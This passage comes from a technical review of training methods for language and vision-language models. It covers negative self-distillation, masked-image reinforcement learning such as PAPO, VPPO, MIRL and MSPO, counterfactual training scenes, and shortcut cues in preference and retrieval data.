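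The same change helps on some tasks. On a chemistry dataset with six types of question, self-distillation gave shorter answers and better scores than GRPO. Kim and colleagues think doubt matters less when the test repeats familiar problem types. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes experiments in which the same privileged information made reasoning models up to 17% worse but helped instruction-tuned ones.

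One problem is that the signal concerns style more than mathematics. Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *RLCSD* that its average size was 0.263 on style tokens such as "Wait" and "Therefore", but 0.083 on numbers, operators and mathematical symbols. To correct this, they show one copy of the model a correct solution and another copy an incorrect one, with identical prompts that call each solution correct. Subtracting one copy's score from the other's cancels much of the effect of having a solution in the prompt.

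### Moving away from a careless copy

Negative self-distillation, which Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, published in September 2026, replaces the better-informed copy with a badly instructed one and reverses the direction of training. It needs no correct answers. For each problem, training goes through four steps:

1. The student writes a solution.
2. The student reads the problem and its solution and writes a bad instruction of two or three sentences. The instruction begins "You are a student who", describes a careless habit, recommends a tempting shortcut and forbids the check that would catch the error.
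3. Two frozen copies of the original model score every token of the student's solution. The reference sees only the problem, and the negative teacher also sees the bad instruction.
4. Training lowers the probability of tokens that the bad instruction made more likely.

Write $p_{\text{ref}}$, $p_{\text{neg}}$ and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that the reference, the negative teacher and the student give to a token the student wrote. The gate is

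$$G = \max(0,\; p_{\text{neg}} - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

and the loss for that token is

$$\frac{G}{2 - p_\theta} + \alpha\, p_{\text{ref}} \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta}, \qquad \alpha = 0.01.$$

The gate is zero for any token whose probability the bad instruction lowers or leaves unchanged. The fraction $1/(2-p_\theta)$ replaces the usual unlikelihood penalty, $-\log(1-p_\theta)$, which grows without limit as $p_\theta$ approaches 1. The last term keeps the student close to the reference.

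Suppose the student has found a value for $x$ and writes "Therefore" instead of checking it. The reference gives this token a probability of 0.5 and the negative teacher gives it 0.8. At the start of training the student matches the reference, so $p_\theta = 0.5$ and the anchor term is zero. The gate is 0.3 and the penalty is $0.3/1.5 = 0.2$.

The size of the update depends on the slope of the loss, not its value. The penalty pushes the token's logit down with strength $G\,p_\theta(1-p_\theta)/(2-p_\theta)^2$, and the anchor pulls it up with strength $\alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(1-p_\theta)$. The table compares "Therefore" with two other tokens the student might have written.

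| Token | $p_{\text{ref}} = p_\theta$ | $p_{\text{neg}}$ | Gate | Push down, usual penalty | Push down, bounded penalty | Pull up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Therefore" | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.0333 | 0.0025 |
| "Wait" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0021 |
| A comma | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |

The bounded penalty barely affects the comma, whose probability rose only by chance. Training does not reward "Wait" because the careless copy avoids it. The probability of "Wait" rises mainly when that of "Therefore" falls, because the lost probability is spread over the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. If we consider "Therefore" alone, the penalty and the anchor balance once its probability has fallen to about 6%, so the anchor keeps training from eliminating the word.

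### What the gains depend on

Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on problems from the MATH dataset with thinking mode off, so the models answered without a long hidden chain of reasoning. The table gives the average change over seven mathematics benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative self-distillation | +2.3 | +7.5 | +6.0 |
| Self-distillation from a copy with the solution | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
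| Reward for confidence (Intuitor) | −0.5 | +1.3 | +1.9 |
| Reward for agreeing with the majority (TTRL) | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The gains were largest on the hard competitions. The 4B model's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 35.8% on AIME 2024 and from 71.2% to 73.1% on the easier MATH-500. On three of the benchmarks, the model also used more words of reflection, 7.5 per answer instead of 3.6, while the copy taught by a teacher that saw the solutions used 2.2. But the number of these words did not closely track the gains in accuracy. On AIME 2024, it rose only from 6.8 to 6.9 while accuracy rose by 12 points.

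There is no accuracy result for training without the gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown. Pei and colleagues compared how heavily different signals weigh style tokens relative to mathematical ones, using the word lists of Pan and colleagues. The ratio was 3.4 for the gate with tailored instructions and 5.4 for self-distillation from the solution. They count a lower ratio as better, but the style list includes "Therefore" and "Wait", the tokens the method ought to change if it works by discouraging hasty conclusions. They also tested training without the anchor. The student drifted far from the reference, and training collapsed after roughly 120 steps.

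Simpler negatives worked about as well as tailored instructions. On four benchmarks, the 4B model gained 7.8 points with instructions tailored to its own solution and 7.3 with instructions written from the problem alone. A random Wikipedia passage, which the prompt offered as possibly useful context, was also competitive. In a variant that used the loss as a reinforcement learning signal, the random passage was the best negative for all three model sizes, and the 8B model gained 5.8 points with it, compared with 2.8 with tailored instructions. Because a passage about an unrelated subject doesn't describe a careless habit, the benefit must come largely from something that bad instructions and distractions have in common.

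Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, offer a candidate. They trained Qwen3-4B, again with thinking mode off, away from a copy of itself that had seen a solution. Whether the solution was right or wrong, the model's answers grew longer. It began to produce reasoning in the format of its thinking mode, and its accuracy jumped, though never to the level it reaches with thinking mode on. Then the answers outgrew the length limit and accuracy collapsed. On a version of the model with no thinking mode, the same training lengthened the answers without improving them.

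Some of negative self-distillation's gains could come from the same reawakening. Its students are also hybrid Qwen3 models, and the original 4B model already scores 75.8% on AIME 2024 with thinking mode on, more than twice what the trained model scores with it off. The gate, the bounded penalty and the anchor may only make the shift gentle enough to last. When Pei and colleagues tested the trained 4B model with thinking mode on, the average gain shrank to 3.0 points. Over half of that came from OlympiadBench, where the untrained model oddly did worse with thinking than without (45.9% against 47.8%). The other six benchmarks gained 1.5 points on average. Training a model that has no thinking mode would test this explanation most clearly.

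Baumann and colleagues got steadier results by training the student towards a copy given a correct solution and away from one given an incorrect solution. The changes in style largely cancelled out, and accuracy improved without response length growing out of control, including in the model with no thinking mode. Unlike negative self-distillation, this method requires knowing which solutions are correct.

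### Real mistakes and acted ones

A model asked to be careless may not make the mistakes it normally makes. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. Under the ordinary prompt, LLaMA-7B suggested posting it in a tweet. Under the harmful prompt, it replied "By all means, please do" and added that there was no justification for the claim, which reads more like an exaggerated imitation of a harmful assistant than a natural failure. Open character training avoids this by omitting an instruction, so its rejected answers are what the student normally says.

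Capable models are also poor at acting less capable. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) told models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian ten- or eleven-year-old who might make mistakes. Real pupils averaged 69%, while the models' scores stayed nearly perfect, and stronger models imitated the pupils worse. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned. These studies compare models with children rather than with the models' own errors, but they suggest that a model told to be careless may still answer too well to supply many useful negatives.

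Training on artificial errors can fail to prepare a model for real ones, even when the artificial errors are realistic. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, planted mistakes in worked multiplications and trained small models to notice and correct them. For gemma-3-1B, 10,000 planted mistakes per step included exact matches for 99% of the natural ones. Yet the trained model noticed only 20% of natural errors, compared with 83% of planted ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the context in which a model goes wrong matters as well as the kind of mistake. In its survey of hallucination tests, *Mycelium* (2026) distinguishes natural errors from those that testers induce by withholding context and those they create directly. It warns that results on created errors may not carry over to natural ones.

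Negative self-distillation avoids part of this problem because the careless copy only scores what the student wrote, so faked mistakes that the student would not make cannot enter the training data. It is still unclear whether the bad instruction raises the probability of the tokens where the student goes wrong. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) measures the signal from a better-informed copy at each marked error. Repeating this measurement on the careless copy, with the random Wikipedia passage for comparison, would show whether the gate opens wider at real errors than at correct steps.

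## Masked images in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does not need rejected answers written in advance. For questions about images, the model usually samples several answers, a program checks each final answer, and GRPO makes the better ones more likely. The reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't encourage the model to use the image on questions it can answer without it. If a photo shows a yellow banana, a model that reads the photo and a model that follows its language prior both answer "yellow" and score 1. In geometry, the problem text often states the lengths and angles that the diagram shows.

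Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO and sorted 200 of its mistakes by hand. In 67% of them the model had misread the image, for instance by attaching a label to the wrong side of a figure. GRPO does penalise a misreading that leads to a wrong answer, so they go too far in blaming it for giving no incentive to use the image. But the penalty is the same whether the wrong answer came from a misreading or an arithmetic slip, and there is no penalty for either if the final answer happens to be right.

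### Scoring one answer under two images

Their method, perception-aware policy optimization (PAPO), adds a comparison with a masked copy of the image:

1. The model samples five answers to a question with the real image.
2. A program divides the image into small square patches and blacks out about 60% of them at random.
3. The model computes the probability of every token in the same five answers under both images.
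4. Training increases the reward and also the divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

With $q$ as the question, $o$ as a sampled answer, $I$ as the real image and $I_m$ as the masked one, training maximises

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I_m)\bigr) - \eta_1 H[\pi_\theta] - \eta_2 H[\pi_\theta^{m}].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I)}{\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I_m)}$ over answers from the real-image run. Contrastive decoding uses the same log ratio to choose tokens, whereas PAPO trains the model to increase it. The divergence term has a weight $\gamma$ of 0.01 or 0.02. It applies to every sampled answer, right or wrong, so it also rewards a confident misreading. The last two terms penalise the entropy of the two runs, and PAPO includes them because of a failure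 described below.

Masking 60 to 80% of the patches worked best. Random masks worked better than masks over the most salient objects. In contrast, PEA-DPO, which uses an image-side preference loss, did best when it masked the key region.

Wang and colleagues report average relative gains of 4.4 to 17.5% over GRPO and DAPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model and skips questions whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. The 17.5% gain is over a DAPO run that collapsed during training. Against steadier baselines, the 7-billion-parameter model gained much less. The table gives this model's average accuracy in percent.

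| Baseline | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| GRPO without the reference penalty | 61.3 | 61.5 |
| DAPO (collapsed) | 55.0 | 63.2 |
| DAPO with an entropy penalty | 62.3 | 63.2 |

About three fifths of the gain over plain GRPO comes from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9 to 89.8%. The collapsed DAPO run, which used no masked images, scored 90.1% on that test. The smaller 3-billion-parameter model benefited more clearly. Without the reference penalty, PAPO raised its average from 50.2 to 53.2%.

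The types of error also changed. Misreadings fell by 30.5%. Of 60 questions that the GRPO model had misread, the PAPO model answered 41% correctly and made a different type of error on 25%.

Other groups found little or no benefit from PAPO at 7 billion parameters. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lists an average of 55.3% for PAPO and 55.0% for DAPO with an entropy penalty. In *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, Cho, Park and Park (2026) retrained the methods on Geometry3K, a smaller set of geometry problems. PAPO averaged 41.1%, compared with 42.0% for GRPO and 40.9% for the untrained model.

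### Absurd predictions under the mask

The KL divergence has no upper limit. Suppose the probability of "green" is 0.9 with the real photo of a green banana and 0.09 with the masked copy. The log ratio is 2.3, and every further tenfold fall in the masked probability adds another 2.3. Raising the real-photo probability from 0.9 to 1 would add only about 0.1. Only the entropy terms directly restrain the model's output on masked images, because the program's checks and the reference penalty apply only to answers to real images.

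A model that cannot see the fruit should still give "green" and "yellow" a reasonable probability. PAPO's divergence term instead rewards it for lowering the probability of whatever it would say with the real photo, even if that leaves only absurd predictions. The image-side preference loss has a similar weakness, but its logistic function makes each further reduction worth less. In PAPO's term, each tenfold reduction is worth as much as the last. The estimate that Wang and colleagues print, $r - \log r - 1$ with $r$ as the probability ratio, would grow even faster, from 6.7 at a ratio of 10 to 94 at a ratio of 100.

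Without the entropy terms, the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at $\gamma = 0.02$. Even with real images, its answers often began sensibly and then drifted into unrelated words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini scored them about 18% lower than the GRPO model's answers for relevance to the question. The divergence also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. The same weights process masked and real images, so training the model towards strange predictions on masked images probably also affects its answers to real ones. Unpredictable text also has more places where the predictions for the two images can differ.

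Larger models, a larger $\gamma$ and completely black images all made collapse more likely or faster. At $\gamma = 0.04$, even the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed, and its average accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for GRPO.

As training collapsed, entropy rose in both runs, meaning that the model spread its probability over more tokens. Wang and colleagues tried four remedies on the larger model. Penalising only the masked run's entropy delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A stronger reference penalty prevented it and gave an average accuracy of 60.4%. Penalising only the real run's entropy gave 61.1%, and penalising both entropies gave 61.7%. The double penalty still failed when its weight was only 0.01 or when $\gamma$ was 0.04.

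The entropy penalty treats a symptom of the problem, because it discourages scattered answers but doesn't stop the model from giving nonsense answers confidently. If the model answers "purple" with 99.9% probability under the mask, the entropy of that run is close to zero, but its divergence from the real-image run is still large.

### Weighting, filtering and direct checks

Three later methods avoid maximising an unlimited divergence.

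| Method | Use of the image contrast | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| PAPO | Quantity to maximise | Entropy penalties |
| VPPO | Weight on answers and tokens | Not itself a reward |
| MIRL | Choice of descriptions, and a small reward for them | A cap on the reward |
| MSPO | None | Not applicable |

Visually-perceptive policy optimization (VPPO), the method of Huang and colleagues, uses the divergence to set how much each token and each answer affects training. After the model samples eight answers, VPPO blacks out each image patch with probability 0.5 and computes the divergence at every token. It updates the model using only the 40% of tokens with the highest divergence. VPPO also multiplies each answer's advantage (its reward relative to the group) by a positive factor that grows with the answer's average divergence, so an answer that depends heavily on the image is rewarded more if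 right and penalized more if wrong.

On eight benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.5% with VPPO and 55.0% with DAPO. Most of the gain came from choosing which tokens to update. Updating only the 40% of tokens that depended most on the image gave 57.1%, compared with 55.7% for the 40% where the model was least certain and 54.8% for a random 40%. The contrast seems to find useful tokens, but in the Geometry3K tests of Cho and colleagues, VPPO and GRPO both averaged 42.0%. VPPO and its DAPO baseline both use an entropy penalty, so PAPO's divergence term is not the only source of instability in this kind of training.

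*MIRL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) applies the contrast before the model starts to reason. The model writes ten descriptions of an image, and the program scores each by how much more probable its tokens are with the image than without it. The model then continues each of the six highest-scoring descriptions twice, producing 12 complete answers. Training rewards the complete answers for correctness and uses the contrast to reward the description tokens separately.

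The program caps the average log ratio at 0.5 before turning it into a reward. Once a description's tokens are on average about 1.65 times as probable with the image as without it, a larger gap doesn't increase the reward, so there is little value in making the blind run's predictions even worse.

MIRL averaged 70.2% with 12 complete answers per question, compared with 69.8% for DAPO with 16. Choosing six descriptions at random lowered the average to 68.7%, and choosing the six lowest-scoring lowered it to 68.0%. Zhang and colleagues report correlations of 0.71 to 0.94 between a description's score and later accuracy, but these come from groups of answers with similar scores, so the relation for individual answers could be much weaker. A high score also doesn't mean that a description is right, since a misreading can depend on the image too.

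Module-specific policy optimization (MSPO), proposed by Cho and colleagues, checks for such misreadings directly, without masked images. GPT-5.6 Luna writes short questions and answers about visible facts, such as the length marked on a line, and the model being trained is tested on them. MSPO uses its accuracy on these questions to train the vision encoder, which turns the image into features, and uses the correctness of its final answer to train the language model and the component that connects it to the encoder. The encoder is therefore not penalised when the model reads a diagram correctly but makes an algebra mistake.

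MSPO averaged 44.0% at 7 billion parameters and 37.2% at 3 billion, about two points above GRPO at both sizes. At 3 billion, adding the checklist update to PAPO raised its average only from 35.5% to 36.0%, which is worse than the checklist with ordinary GRPO. The checklist method has better information than PAPO because another model supplied correct readings of each image, so its advantage does not show that separating the modules is enough by itself.

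### Training on gray canvases

Higher scores after training on images do not show that the model learned anything from the images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the training images. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on Geometry3K for 100 steps of GRPO, using the real images, captions, no images or plain gray canvases. They then tested every version with the real images. The untrained model scored 17.5%. The table gives each version's gain over that score in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

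| Training material | Gain, real images at test | Share of real-image gain | Gain, no images at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 23.8 | 100% | 3.6 |
| Captions | 17.1 | 72% | 3.7 |
| No images | 13.7 | 57% | 4.4 |
| Gray canvases | 12.5 | 52% | 3.2 |

At 7 billion parameters, training on gray canvases recovered 78% of the gain (95% interval 64 to 92%), based on one run of each kind.

In the last column, the models trained without images still needed images at test. This is consistent with the rest of the table, because a model can use images at test without having learned from them during this training. The original model could already read some diagrams. Training without images could have improved its geometry or its habits of working through a problem, which would let it do more with what it read. Better formatting does not explain the whole gain. On the 497 questions where the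 untrained model had already given a readable answer, training on gray canvases still recovered 51% of the real-image gain.

To find out which skills had changed, Ye and colleagues used plots with labelled points. In one task, an arrow marks a point and the model reads its coordinate. In another, the question only names the point, so the model must find it first. The plots come in counterfactual pairs, and the model must get both answers right. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both, so it scores zero.

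Reading a marked point improved by 14.3 percentage points with real training images and by 13.8 with gray canvases. Locating a named point barely changed with real images (+1.8) and got slightly worse with gray ones (−2.8).

This got worse with longer training on real images. In two runs of 400 steps, the Geometry3K score rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. Accuracy at locating named points first rose slightly, then fell to 40.7% and 41.3%, below the untrained model's 45.5%. These runs also trained the vision encoder and used an unfiltered dataset and a different reward, so the length of training may not be the only cause.

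The mistakes of the gray-canvas runs suggest that training changed the model's answering habits. Each of the three runs failed on 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved. All three were wrong on the same 40 images and gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. In 14 of those 39 cases, they answered 1 when the correct answer was −1. At least one run with real images made the same mistake on 29 of the 39, so the training images cannot have produced these errors.

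### Questions that cannot be answered blind

Ye and colleagues propose to fix this by changing the questions and keeping ordinary GRPO. A suitable question must be impossible to answer without the image, and the model must sometimes get it right. The second condition matters because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same question. If each answer is right with probability $p$, a group of five contains both right and wrong answers with probability $1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$. This is 94% at $p = 0.5$ but only 5% at $p = 0.99$.

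They wrote a program that draws labelled points and generates questions about them, such as what the x-coordinate is of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. The question doesn't name the point, so the model has to find it. In one picture the lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1). In the paired picture K8 has moved to (6, −1), so the answer to the same question changes from −1 to 6. In other pairs a different point becomes the lowest, or the picture changes without changing the answer. In a second question, the model has to give the lowest point's label.

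The twins are separate training examples with separate rewards, so always guessing −1 earns a reward for only one picture of K8. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly in only 133 of 46,080 attempts without the image.

Ye and colleagues trained that model on 2,880 questions about scenes with 8 or 12 points, then tested it on new scenes with 20. Its accuracy at finding the target and reading its coordinate rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and to 87.5% after 100. The reward had passed 97% of its maximum by step 13, but accuracy on scenes with 12 and 20 points kept rising until step 75, so stopping when the reward levelled off would have lost much of the gain.

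Replacing the test images with gray canvases reduced accuracy to zero, and doing the same to the training images removed essentially all of the gain from training. At step 30, models trained with real images scored an average of 35.4 percentage points higher than models trained with gray canvases, over four pairs of runs. The gray-canvas models scored 3.3 points below the untrained model.

The models in the gray-canvas control almost never answered correctly during training, so they received very little reward and might have learned nothing whatever the reason the reward was low. In another control that avoids this problem, Ye and colleagues kept the real images but added a caption that usually let the model work out the answer. These models earned nearly full reward by step 30 but gained only 12.0 points when tested with the image alone, compared with 32.3 for training without captions.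 The images and rewards were the same, but the caption offered an easier way to earn the reward.

The skill carried over to related tasks. Accuracy at locating named points rose from 76.8 to 94.8% on a separate set of plots made before the training questions. But accuracy at reading marked points and table cells in other visual formats changed by at most 5.3 points, and the idea was not tested on photographs. The vision encoder was frozen throughout, so the language model learned to make better use of features it already received.

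Training only on these scenes also lowered accuracy on ordinary held-out questions from 50.9 to 41.9%, mostly because of multiple-choice items. When one third of the training questions were constructed and two thirds were ordinary, accuracy was 51.9%, and the model kept 27.5 of the 33.0 points it had gained on 20-point scenes. Training on ordinary questions alone raised general accuracy more, to 54.8%, but left performance on the scenes unchanged. Each mixture had only one training run.

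### A new task or a new loss term

Ye and colleagues never added a masked-image term, so there is no direct comparison between their approach and PAPO. Their counterfactual scenes push a model to use the image by rewarding correctness, so a model that misreads the plot loses reward, whereas PAPO rewards dependence on the image even when the reading is wrong. A model also cannot raise its score on the scenes by making strange predictions for a masked image, because the training includes no masked images.

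PAPO's term also seems unsuited to many questions. If the text gives the answer, a model should reach the same answer with the image masked, but the term rewards it for becoming less sure. If the answer is visible only in the image, the model's outputs with and without the mask already differ whenever it reads the image correctly, so the term adds less. The term could help most on questions that a model can answer either by guessing or by using the image. When all five sampled answers are right, GRPO alone gets no training signal from them, while PAPO's term still rewards dependence on the image.

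PAPO's practical advantage is that it works with existing questions and photographs, so no one has to build new data. However, its extra scoring lengthened each training step at 7 billion parameters from 259 to 367 seconds. Counterfactual scenes need a program that stores every relevant fact and can change one of them, which is easy for plotted points but much harder for a street scene.

Testing on the 20-point scenes could settle part of the question. Ordinary GRPO on Geometry3K barely changed the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on them, which was 47% before training and 46% after. If adding PAPO's term to the same training raised that accuracy, and replacing the real images with gray canvases removed the gain, then the term would have made the model learn from images that ordinary GRPO had left largely unused.

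## When the negatives teach a shortcut, and how to tell

Whether the contrast enters through a preference loss or a reward, training strengthens whatever separates the favoured answers from the others. For the green banana, the DPO optimum gives "green" a reward 2.30 higher than "yellow", because the pairs favour it ten to one. Now suppose that 76% of chosen answers open with "In the image" and only 24% of rejected ones do, whatever colour follows. The same formula gives answers with that opening an advantage of

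$$\log\frac{0.76}{0.24} - \log\frac{0.24}{0.76} = 2.31.$$

The opening phrase matters as much as the colour, although it contains no information about the banana. The phrase is a shortcut, a feature that separates chosen from rejected answers but isn't the behaviour the designers wanted.

### Traces of how the text was made

The clearest evidence comes from document search. Developers train a search model to score a relevant document above several irrelevant ones. The irrelevant ones are usually real documents that a keyword search ranks highly but nobody marked as relevant. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write misleading documents to use instead. The table shows how well a small Qwen3 model ranked its top ten results after training, on a scale from 0 to 100.

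| Irrelevant documents used in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random real documents | 66.5 | 54.5 | 76.7 | 53.6 |
| 15 high-ranking real documents | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| Generated documents only | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 real and 3 generated | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 |
| 15 real and 3 generated, with both remedies | 71.8 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 59.0 |

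When every relevant training document was real and every irrelevant one was generated, the model could tell them apart by their origin and ignore the query. The test documents were all real, so this rule was useless and ranking quality fell sharply. Adding just three generated documents to 15 real ones lowered the score on three of the four test sets.

During training on the mixture, the generated documents soon became too easy. Their weight in the loss fell by more than a factor of 1,000, while the real documents stayed hard. Zhang and colleagues also report that the gradients from generated documents stayed large and drifted away from relevance. That is hard to reconcile with such a small weight, but the lower test scores show that the generated documents did harm.

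One remedy was to improve the generated documents by having the language model list what a document must contain to answer the query, then write one that broke one requirement and imitated the style of the collection. This reduced the share of generated documents in clusters made up entirely of generated documents from about 24% to 3%. Yet training only on the improved documents still gave scores of 34.6, 11.2, 0.1 and 0.0, so they kept enough signs of their origin to ruin the model. The second remedy was an extra loss term that spread out the generated documents' similarity scores, which made their origin harder to infer from the score. On TriviaQA, the first remedy alone reached 57.6, the second alone 57.1, and both together 59.0.

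Preference pairs whose two answers have different authors, as in part of BPO's data, share this weakness. The damage should be milder, because a model that learns an annotator's style can still answer questions.

In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) tried to make the chosen and rejected answers identical except for the error. They took correct answers from an instruction dataset and had GPT-4o change only the words that matter to the question. If the correct answer is "There are four planes visible in the image", the rejected answer is the same sentence with "six" in place of "four". On average, the two answers differed by 6 word edits and 3 tokens in length, compared with 30 to 97 edits and 15 to 27 tokens in four earlier datasets.

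Even in these pairs, length is a clue to which answer was rejected. In their analysis, the rejected answer is longer in 79% of pairs, usually by a single token. In POVID's data, it is longer in 76% of pairs, by 13 tokens on average. Always preferring the shorter answer would therefore rank about the same share of pairs correctly in both datasets. A one-token difference is much harder to exploit, but matching the average lengths does not make the rejected answer shorter as often as it is longer.

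The learning curves suggest that the closer match helped. A model trained on POVID's pairs soon ranked every chosen answer above the rejected one, whereas accuracy on the edited pairs rose slowly and did not reach 100%. A model that ranks all its training pairs correctly within a few steps has probably found an easy cue. On NaturalBench, which combines paired images and questions so that always answering "yes" or always answering "no" fails, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 12.7 before training, 13.1 with POVID and 14.5 with the edited pairs. Training on the edited pairs raised the 13-billion-parameter version from 14.9 to 18.2, but the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B only from 32.0 to 32.8. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered the scores of all three models, so the gains depended on the rejected answers.

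Training also shifted the models from leaning towards "yes" on yes/no questions to leaning towards "no", most of all the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. Wadhawan and colleagues treat this as a cure for the original bias, but it could equally be a new bias. The lean towards "no" can't fully explain the gain, because NaturalBench uses paired questions. On POPE, which doesn't pair its questions this way, accuracy changed by less than a point for both LLaVA models.

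Before training, designers can check for surface traces by testing how well a classifier that uses only word counts separates chosen answers from rejected ones. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used such a classifier, naive Bayes, to separate two kinds of model answer. It was right 68 to 82% of the time on answers to many different questions. When both kinds of answer came from paraphrases of one question about one image, it was right 45 to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

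### When the blind answer is correct

The number of false negatives a pipeline creates depends on how often blind answers are correct. Asadi and colleagues report the accuracy of three frontier models on multiple-choice questions without the images. The models answered 32 to 45% correctly on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, 38 to 49% on the medical test MedXpertQA, and 45 to 50% on the college-level test MMMU-Pro. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses. If GPT-5.1 could reliably answer a share $k$ of MicroVQA's questions and guessed evenly among five options on the rest, its 44% accuracy implies $k + 0.2(1-k) = 0.44$, so $k$ is about 0.30.

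An accuracy of 40% without the photo is therefore realistic. Suppose a developer has photos of 40 yellow bananas and 60 green ones, and the model only names those two colours. Without a photo it always says "yellow", which is right 40 times. With the photo it is right for 36 of the yellow bananas and 44 of the green ones. For each banana, the developer uses the answer given with the photo as the chosen one.

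| Photo | Chosen | Rejected | Pairs | Lesson about colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | yellow | yellow | 36 | None |
| Yellow | green | yellow | 4 | Wrong |
| Green | green | yellow | 44 | Right |
| Green | yellow | yellow | 16 | None |

In the first row, both the preferred and the rejected answer are correct. If both are the single word "yellow", the pair has no effect. If they are full sentences, DPO lowers the probability of a correct statement because of its wording, and may lower the probability of both because the sentences are similar. The second row is worse, because the model learns to replace a correct answer with a misreading.

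In all 48 pairs that could teach the model about colour, the preferred answer is "green". The model could get every one right by preferring "green" for all bananas, without looking at the photos. Its original expectation that bananas are yellow was sound, since most are, and training would have replaced it with a worse one.

Filtering by correctness keeps only the 44 pairs in the third row, in which the chosen answer is right and the rejected one is wrong. Every label is now correct, but "always green" still satisfies all 44 pairs, because the filter removes the cases in which the expected answer was right. To remove the shortcut, the developer has to restore the 36 yellow photos with "yellow" as chosen and "green" as rejected. "Always green" then satisfies only 44 of 80 pairs, or 55%, while a model that reads the photo correctly satisfies all 80. The blind run cannot supply the rejected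 answers for the restored pairs, because it never produces "green".

The same selection effect appears in a method for cleaning benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, on which GPT-5.1's accuracy *with* the images was 15.4%, compared with 61.5% on the full set. Random guessing among five options would give 20%. Poor vision alone should not push a model below chance, so the text of the remaining questions probably points towards wrong answers. The cleaned benchmark therefore tests both how well a model sees and how well it resists misleading text. Asadi and colleagues advise using it only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

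Blind answers may also come in different kinds. Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that a model sometimes answers from the wording of the question and at other times behaves as if it had an image, inventing what it shows. An invented image would often make a useful negative, while an answer drawn from the wording may reflect sound knowledge. They measure how far the wording helps with

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{“What is the answer?”}).$$

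For the 2-billion-parameter model Ovis2.5, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question text typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. The average was −0.41 on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. A developer with the correct answers could compute this index before training and treat blind answers to high-scoring questions with suspicion.

The evidence for two separate mechanisms is still thin. Ben-Levi and colleagues labelled an answer as a mirage if the model gave nearly the same answer with and without the image, and as genuine if the model complained about the missing image. Linear classifiers trained on activations from the run with the image distinguished the two 57 to 75% of the time on individual benchmarks. Classifiers that used the difference between the two runs' activations reached 71 to 97%, but that test is close to circular because the labels already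 depend on how similar the two runs are. The researchers present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis.

### Saying less

A model can reduce its hallucinations by describing less of the image. Objects mentioned late in a caption are more often invented, so a model that stops early loses some real objects and a larger share of the false ones. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured how much of the reduction in hallucinations this explains, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and four public preference-trained versions of it. None of the four was trained with blind answers as negatives, but they show how preference training can affect hallucination scores.

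To imitate early stopping, Lee added a constant to the untrained model's logit for the token that ends a caption. A larger constant makes the model stop sooner. For each trained model, he raised the constant until the untrained model named the same share of real objects, then compared the two models' hallucinations. The table gives percentages, except for the word counts. The last column follows from the differences Lee reports.

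| Model | Object mentions that are invented | Real objects covered | Words per caption | Invented mentions, untrained model at same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.4 | 80.5 | 90 | |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 93 | 7.6 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 78 | 6.3 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 75 | 6.8 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 84 | 10.6 |

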